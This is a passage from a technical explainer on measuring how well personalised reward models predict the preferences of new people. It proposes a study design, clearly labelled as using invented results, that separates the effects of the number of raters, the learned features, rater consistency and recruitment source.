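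Leaving out Dita removes both this comparison and all her other labels, so the 0.5 combines the out-of-sample gap with the participation gap. The model may have memorised this choice, or it may have learned something from her other choices that helps predict it. To separate the two gaps, the team would have had to hold back a few of each person's labels in the runs that included that person.

Verhoeven and colleagues address the danger of confusing differences between comparisons with differences between people. They point out that memorisation scores vary much more within each person's comparisons than between people. That makes it unlikely that a few unusual people explain the patterns, but it doesn't show how large the participation gap is. If leaving out any person lowered the model's accuracy on that person by 5 points, the scores wouldn't vary between people, but the participation gap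 would still be 5 points.

#### Which chatbot wrote the answer

To find out what the reward models had learned, the team fitted a second, small model that predicted the scores from about a hundred properties of each comparison. In PRISM, the most important property was which of 21 chatbots had written the two responses. The reward models weren't given this information, but they could detect a chatbot's style, and they strongly favored some chatbots over others. When a person had rejected a response from a favored chatbot, the reward models predicted the choice badly unless they had been trained on that choice.

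This kind of shortcut can also raise the score for new people. Participants in PRISM mostly agreed about which chatbots were better, and the new people judged responses from the same 21 chatbots. A reward model could therefore predict their choices fairly well by recognising responses from popular chatbots. This would not help it predict which of two drafts a user prefers when both come from the same newer chatbot.

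The models also tended to predict that people would prefer long answers that do what the prompt asks. Choices that fit this pattern were easy to predict for people outside the training data. In PRISM, the choices that the models got right only after training on them were often for very short answers, sometimes a single word. A model can memorise an exception such as Dita's preference for short answers and still get it wrong for Eli.

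#### Who was harder to predict

In Community Alignment, all four responses came from the same language model, so recognising the chatbot couldn't help the reward models predict choices. Here, facts about the person were the best predictors of how well the reward models did on people outside the training data. Most of this effect came from people with no more than a secondary education, whose choices the models predicted much worse when they were left out of the training data.

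The team looked for an explanation and found no difference between this group and the others in their English or in the topics they discussed. The clearest difference was that nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's makers added to include more people with less education. In the first wave, about nine in ten people had finished some form of post-secondary education.

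A random split of the first wave would not have revealed the problem, because that wave contained almost nobody from this group. But we can't tell from the study whether education or recruitment was responsible, because only about 2% of the participants, or some 15 people, came from the first wave and had at most a secondary education. People in the second wave may also have given less consistent answers. A model can memorise inconsistent answers but can't predict them for people outside the training data, so inconsistency alone would produce high memorisation scores.

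The study wasn't a full test on a later wave, either, because around 80 of the roughly 100 people in the second wave were in the training data in each run. The models did poorly on the remaining 20 or so even after training on many people like them. Holding out the whole second wave would show how well a model trained only on the first wave predicts the second, and it could well do worse.

(The team held each person out only five times, and the second model explained no more than about 40% of the variation in memorisation scores. The authors describe their findings as associations, not causes. On PRISM, a smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results.)

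### People from another country or platform

Recruiting more raters can shrink the participation gap within a pool, but it can't make the pool look like a different population. Let $q(\xi)$ be how common an example is among the outsiders, with the other symbols as before. For a user-blind model, the difference between its loss on the outsiders and its loss on the raters' new labels is

$$\underbrace{\int \ell(\xi)\,\big[q(\xi)-p(\xi)\big]\,d\xi}_{\text{a different population}}+\underbrace{\int \ell(\xi)\,\big[p(\xi)-\hat p(\xi)\big]\,d\xi}_{\text{participation gap}}$$

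The second term approaches zero as the team recruits more raters from its usual population, but the first term doesn't. Yuan's team draws the same distinction between its setting, where the training data come to resemble the target population as more clients join, and ordinary tests on unfamiliar data, where they never do.

Community Alignment offers a simple way to estimate the first term for two countries. A team could train a model on most of the American participants, then compare its accuracy on the rest with its accuracy on the Indian participants. Both test groups would be new people, so any lower accuracy on the Indian participants would come from the change of country and the differences that go with it.

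The choice of questions varies with country, since the participants wrote most of the prompts themselves. If people in India asked about subjects that are harder to judge, a model would predict their ratings less accurately even if people in both countries had identical tastes. About 2% of the conversations in the dataset began with a prompt that the researchers supplied so that several people would start from the same one. Comparing the countries on those prompts would remove much of the problem, but the English-language part of the dataset may contain only a few hundred such conversations.

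Switching platforms changes even more at once. PRISM's participants scored responses from many chatbots on a scale from 1 to 100, while those in Community Alignment picked their favorite of four responses from a single language model. Verhoeven's models were about 69% accurate on new people in Community Alignment after training on others from the same dataset. If a model trained on PRISM scored 60% there, the gap of roughly 9 points could come from differences in the people, the prompts, the responses or the rating format. To isolate the effect of the people, a team would have to show both groups the same responses in the same format.

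The responses must also give people something to disagree about. Verhoeven and colleagues report that the Community Alignment paper found that the answers in PRISM expressed much the same social and cultural values, despite coming from 21 models. Participants with very different values may therefore have had few chances to show their differences. The four responses in Community Alignment take more varied positions because of how they were generated.

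A team that can't recruit outsiders can still adjust its average for groups it has too few of. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time for new people with a post-secondary education and 62% of the time for those without one. If the second group makes up 14% of the test people, the overall score is 68.9%. If it makes up half of the chatbot's users, a better estimate for them is 66%. The adjustment assumes that test people without a post-secondary education choose the way users without one would. Traits like education are weak predictors of most preferences, so a pool can match the users on every trait in the survey and still have different preferences.

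## Experiments that show why performance on new people differs

Suppose a user-aware model correctly predicts 76% of its raters' new choices and 70% of new people's choices. The gap may arise because the team has too few raters or too few labels from each new person, because the shared features suit only the raters, or because the raters happen to be easier to predict. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. The team can't tell from the two accuracy figures which explanation is right, but it can find out with a single study if it plans the study before collecting labels.

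### The study

The team recruits 600 people at random from its chatbot's users. Everyone first labels the same 60 comparisons, called the common block. The team then randomly assigns 400 of them to be raters and the other 200 to be new people. Each rater labels 80 more comparisons for training, which differ from rater to rater and share no prompts with the common block. Two weeks later, all 600 people repeat ten comparisons from the block. The team also recruits 200 people, called outsiders, through a different platform. They too label the common block and repeat ten comparisons. The study takes 88,000 labels in total.

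The model never trains on the common block. Twenty of its comparisons serve as everyone's adaptation set, and the other 40 are the test.

The team draws lots after the common block for two reasons. Raters who had already labelled 80 comparisons would be more practised, or more tired, than new people when they reached the test. Some raters would also quit the longer job, leaving an unusually patient group.

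Using the same comparisons for everyone also keeps differences in the material from affecting the gap, as they may have in the InstructGPT test. The tests by Orlikowski and colleagues have a similar problem, because their known annotators rated texts that were absent from training, while their new annotators could rate texts that were used in training. The two scores therefore differ in the texts as well as the people.

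| Experiment | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Number of raters | 100, 200 or 400 raters | 8,000 training labels, the training steps and the test |
| 2. Two models, two groups | Whether the model knows who the person is, and whether that person was a rater | The training labels, the underlying language model and the test |
| 3. Shuffled IDs | Which rater ID each training label carries | The labels, and the number of labels per ID |
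| 4. Refitted weights | Whether raters keep their learned weights or get new ones from 20 labels | The shared features and the test |
| 5. Repeats | The day | The person and the comparison |
| 6. Outsiders | Where the team recruits the test people | The model, the comparisons and the instructions |

The next table gives results for all the experiments except the first, whose results come later. All figures from this study are invented to show how to read such results.

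| Invented results | Raters | New people | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-blind model | 68% | 67% | 61% |
| User-aware model, weights learned in training | 76% | – | – |
| User-aware model, weights fitted to 20 labels | 73% | 70% | 66% |
| The same, after training with shuffled IDs | 68% | 67% | 61% |
| People who make the same choice on a repeat | 82% | 82% | 81% |

If true accuracy varies between people by 5.6 points, as in earlier examples, the difference between raters and new people has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The absolute scores are less certain because the test has only 40 comparisons. If accuracy varies between comparisons with a standard deviation of 25 points, a different set of 40 could easily move every score by 4 points. The shift would be similar for every group, so it would mostly cancel out of the differences between them. A team that needs precise absolute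 scores could use several common blocks and give each one to some raters and some new people.

### Is the gain personal?

The user-blind model scores 68% for raters and 67% for new people. The difference is about one standard error, so random assignment seems to have produced two similar groups. The user-aware model scores 8 points higher than the user-blind model for raters, but only 3 points higher for new people, who have supplied 20 labels each. Its gap between the two groups is therefore 6 points, 5 of which come from the personal part of the model.

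All four scores are needed to determine whether a model does better on its own raters than on new people and whether personal information would help. *PEBS* (2026), for example, describes a user-blind model that trained on 1,113 PRISM participants and correctly predicted 64.00% of the choices of 278 others. This is a proper test on new people, but that score alone isn't enough to determine either.

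If the user-aware model had done no better than the user-blind one even for raters, the reason would probably be either that people have much the same tastes or that the features miss the ways their tastes differ. The repeats help distinguish between these explanations, as explained below.

An 8-point gain for raters could also come from the user-aware model's extra parameters, or from extra time its developers may have spent tuning it. To check, the team shuffles the rater IDs across the training labels and trains the model again. Ana's label on the wine question might now carry Dita's ID, but each ID keeps the same number of labels. The team then fits weights to each person's real adaptation labels.

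In the invented results, shuffling the rater IDs brings all three scores down to those of the user-blind model. The gain therefore depended on knowing which labels came from the same rater. If the model had still scored 70% on new people, the IDs would have contributed nothing to that gain.

A single shuffle could give an unusual result by chance. If the team shuffles the IDs 19 times and the model does better with the real IDs than with any of the shuffled ones, the probability of that happening by luck is one in 20. If the model also receives other information that identifies the rater, such as age and country, the team has to shuffle it together with the ID.

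Kaufmann and colleagues used this kind of control for a different signal, response time. Their method learns how strong a preference is from how quickly the person answered. On simulated data, it matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% of the comparisons. They then shuffled the response times and trained again, which showed that the improvement came from the information in the times and not from the new training procedure.

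Another check is to swap adaptation sets between new people, so that the model fits Eli's weights to someone else's labels. The model's accuracy on Eli's choices should then fall to the user-blind level or below, since the weights reflect the wrong person's taste. If it stays at 70%, the model has learned something from the 20 labels that applies to everyone, such as which style of answer people prefer in this block.

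### Refitting the raters' weights

Raters have two advantages over new people in the user-aware model. Each rater's weights come from 80 labels instead of 20, and the shared features were shaped by the raters' choices. The refitting test removes the first advantage and leaves the second:

1. Freeze the shared features and delete the raters' learned weights.
2. Fit new weights for each rater to their 20 adaptation labels, with the same starting point and number of steps as for new people.
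3. Test raters and new people on the same 40 comparisons.

The 6-point gap then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{76-70}_{\text{whole gap}}=\underbrace{(76-73)}_{\text{more labels}}+\underbrace{(73-70)}_{\text{features that suit the raters}}$$

Refitting lowers the raters' accuracy from 76% to 73%, so having more labels accounts for 3 points. The team could gain roughly the same amount by asking each new person for 80 labels.

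The other 3 points of the gap remain even though both groups now have the same number of labels on the same comparisons. People were assigned to the groups at random, so apart from chance, the only remaining difference is that the features were trained on the raters' other choices. For example, one feature might combine a liking for short answers with a liking for brand names because Dita happens to have both. Twenty labels are enough to give this feature a large weight for her, but it doesn't describe Eli, who likes short answers and dislikes brand names. The standard error is 0.8 points, so this part of the gap is probably between 1.4 and 4.6 points.

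If the refitted raters had scored 70%, that would have meant the features worked equally well for both groups and the raters' whole advantage came from having more labels. A score still at 76% would have meant the extra labels made no difference and the advantage came entirely from the features.

If the features are the cause, the team can recruit more raters or use fewer features, choosing the number of features by accuracy on a separate group of held-out people.

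Published comparisons often mix these two causes because known people supply more labels than new ones. This happens in the Reddit tests by Cai and colleagues, and in the simulated test where the method from *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* lost 13 points on new users. Refitting the known users' weights to as few labels as the new users had would show how much of that loss came from the smaller number of labels.

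No published study seems to have refitted raters' weights in this way on real people's preferences. This is difficult with public data because there are few preference pairs per person. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) prepared data from Chatbot Arena and PRISM for personalised reward models, keeping only people with at least five pairs. The median was still only seven pairs per person for Chatbot Arena and 22 for PRISM. If 20 of a person's 22 pairs were used for adaptation, only two would be left for testing.

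### More raters from the same number of labels

The refitting test suggests that more raters would help, and the team can check this without collecting any new labels. It trains the model on 8,000 of its 32,000 training labels, chosen in three ways:

| Invented results | Training labels | Refitted raters | New people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 raters, 80 labels each | 8,000 | 71% | 65% |
| 200 raters, 40 labels each | 8,000 | 71% | 67% |
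| 400 raters, 20 labels each | 8,000 | 70% | 68% |
| 400 raters, 80 labels each | 32,000 | 73% | 70% |

Accuracy on new people rises with the number of raters, although the amount of training data is the same in the first three rows. The part of the gap that comes from the features also shrinks, from 6 points with 100 raters to 2 points with 400. Features that have to work for 400 people are less likely to depend on the quirks of a few.

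The last row shows how much another 24,000 labels improve accuracy on new people. If the team has 100 raters with 80 labels each, adding 300 raters with 80 labels each raises accuracy by 5 points. Accuracy rises by only 2 points if the team already has 400 raters with 20 labels each and collects 60 more from each of them. For this team, a label from a new rater improves accuracy more than another label from an existing rater, before counting the cost of recruitment.

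If accuracy had stayed level, it would have meant that 100 raters already represented the population well enough. If it had fallen, the likely reason would have been that 20 labels per rater were too few to learn the features, a possibility that the theory of shared features allows for.

This experiment needs three controls. Each training label must come from a different comparison, because 400 raters who all judged the same 20 comparisons would teach the model about only 20 pairs of answers. The number of training steps must stay the same, but Barreto and colleagues let it change when they varied the number of simulated raters. The team should also repeat the experiment with different random groups of 100 raters, since one group might be unusually typical of the population.

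The closest published precedent uses handwriting. Yuan and colleagues fixed the total number of images of digits and varied how many writers they came from. At one extreme, 5% of the writers supplied 128 images each, and at the other, 80% supplied eight each. Accuracy was better with more writers, both on new images by the same writers and on images by new ones. (In a separate experiment that kept the number of images per writer fixed, more writers also tended to reduce the participation gap, but there the total amount of data grew too.)

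An experiment with human preferences seems to contradict this. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the Yuan cited earlier) trained reward models on people's choices between clips of simulated robots. They used 10, 25, 50 or 100 annotators but kept the total number of comparisons the same. They then trained a robot with each reward model and measured how well it did its task. With ordinary reward models, which use the same scores for everyone, the robots did worse as the number of annotators grew.

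The team's own model combines four scoring networks and weights each one according to the clip. Its results hardly changed with the number of annotators. With ten annotators, it did about as well as an otherwise identical model with one network, but with 100 it did better, scoring 84.3 against 77.4 on the benchmark's scale.

These results don't show that more raters make predictions for new people worse. The team tested no new annotators and scored the robots with the benchmark's own formula. A larger group may disagree more about what good running looks like, so its average opinion can match that formula less closely even if it estimates public taste better. The study does suggest that a user-blind model may not learn well from a more varied pool. No published study seems to have varied the number of raters while keeping the total number of labels fixed, and then measured accuracy on new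 people's preferences between chatbot answers.

### How consistent people are with themselves

No model can predict choices that people make at random. To find out how much of the error comes from such choices, the team asks everyone to judge ten of the test comparisons again, with their earlier choices hidden and the order of the two answers swapped. In the invented results, people choose the same answer 82% of the time.

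This doesn't mean that the best possible accuracy is 82%. The agreement rate between InstructGPT's labelers gave a range for the best user-blind accuracy, and the same arithmetic for one person's repeated choices gives a range for any model. If $a$ is the average rate of matching choices, the ceiling $C$ on accuracy satisfies

$$a\;\le\; C\;\le\;\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

With $a=0.82$, the ceiling is between 82% and 90%. It is 82% if people always make the same choice on 64% of the comparisons and choose at random on the rest, and 90% if they make their usual choice nine times in ten on every comparison.

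*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes one way such errors could arise. In its model, a rater judges each comparison carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise tosses a coin. If a careful rater always makes the same choice and lapses are independent, two choices match with probability $(1+\eta^2)/2$, and the ceiling is $(1+\eta)/2$. A matching rate of 82% then gives $\eta=0.8$ and a ceiling of 90%, the top of the range.

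The user-aware model scores 76%, which is 6 to 14 points below the ceiling for its raters, so better features could still help. If it had scored 81%, much of the remaining error might have come from the raters' own inconsistency. The repeats also help to explain why a user-aware model might do no better than a user-blind one. If people are consistent with themselves but often disagree with one another, their tastes differ and the features don't capture the differences.

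Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between the accuracy of a model that ignores the user and people's consistency with their own labels. In the invented results, this gap is at least 15 points for new people, and adaptation has gained only 3 of those points. Dong's team had no repeated labels from the Reddit labelers, so it couldn't calculate the gap for them and put a question mark in place of their consistency. The team's simulated users were perfectly consistent by construction. It guesses that real people's consistency is no higher than 0.9.

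The ten people who repeated comparisons for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were less consistent, choosing the same side again in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%), which would put the ceiling on accuracy between 68% and 80%. Because people often changed their minds about slight preferences, the team tested its reward model only on strong ones. The model, which uses what a chatbot remembers about the user, correctly predicted 72.8% of choices by people who were not in its training data, compared with 59.6% for a language model acting as a judge.

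For strong preferences, where people took the same side 73.9% of the time, the ceiling would be between 74% and 85%. The reward model may therefore have anywhere from almost no room to about 12 points of room to improve. Only 46 of the repeated comparisons began with a strong preference, too few to narrow this range. The formula for two choices is also only approximate here, because people could answer "about the same" on either occasion, and someone who moved from a strong preference to a tie didn't take the same side.

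Asking people back to check their consistency is expensive, and some won't come. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a cheaper check that uses a single session. If Ana prefers answer A to B and B to C, she should prefer A to C. However, someone who tosses a coin for each of the three comparisons will still pass 75% of the time. Ana may also break the rule for a good reason, such as judging two of the pairs on accuracy and the third on style. The check can't detect inconsistency in rankings like those in InstructGPT, because a ranking always follows the rule.

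Agreement between groups of raters doesn't show whether each rater would give the same answer again, which can only be measured by asking them twice. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of how people want advertising to appear in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human labels into random halves and compared the preferences in each half. The reliability was about 0.97, and the paper warns that this isn't a ceiling on human performance. If 70% of each half prefer the same answer, the halves agree perfectly, but the people in them might still choose differently a week later.

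### A separately recruited group

The last experiment tests how much the results depend on where the team recruits people. The user-blind model's accuracy is 61% on the outsiders, compared with 67% on new people. The adapted model's accuracy is 66% on the outsiders, compared with 70% on new people.

On the repeats, the outsiders made the same choice 81% of the time, almost as often as everyone else, which rules out the explanation that they answered more carelessly. Verhoeven and colleagues couldn't rule out carelessness for the second wave of recruits in Community Alignment.

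The outsiders probably have different tastes. Adaptation helps them by 5 points, compared with 3 for new people, which makes sense if the average outsider is further from the raters' average. To test whether the remaining 4-point difference comes from the features, the team could ask the outsiders for more adaptation labels. If their accuracy then stays well below that of new people with the same number of labels, the raters probably never taught the model some of the features that the outsiders care about.

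OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it. When choosing the best of four texts, its authors agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with hired labelers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Random choices would give 25% agreement. The two groups chose differently despite written instructions and about 100 example comparisons.

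Ouyang and colleagues had separately hired labelers test the finished InstructGPT chatbots, but not the reward model. No published study of human preferences seems to have combined repeated labels, a random division of participants into raters and new people, and a separately recruited group.

### From result to remedy

Given these results, the team in the example should spend most of its next budget on new raters and recruit many of them through the outsiders' platform. It can also invite new users to label more than 20 comparisons, which might improve performance by up to 3 points for those who do. The team should check the results with shuffled IDs first, because if the gain remains after shuffling, the other results for the user-aware model are hard to interpret.

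| Result | Likely diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The user-aware model's gain survives shuffled IDs | The gain comes from extra parameters, tuning or a leak | Correct the comparison and run it again |
| Refitting brings raters down to the level of new people | Raters' only advantage was having more labels | More labels per new person |
| Refitted raters still do better than new people | The shared features fit the raters too closely | More raters, or fewer features |
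| With total labels fixed, accuracy on new people rises with the number of raters | The pool is too small to represent the population | More raters |
| With total labels fixed, accuracy on new people falls as the number of raters grows | Each rater gives too few labels to learn the features | More labels per rater |
| Knowing the person doesn't help even for raters, who are consistent but disagree with one another | The features miss the ways in which people differ | Better features |
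| Accuracy is close to the consistency ceiling | People's own wavering causes most of the errors | None from the model; clearer comparisons may help |
| Accuracy is good for new people but poor for equally consistent outsiders | The pool lacks some of the outsiders' tastes | Different recruitment |
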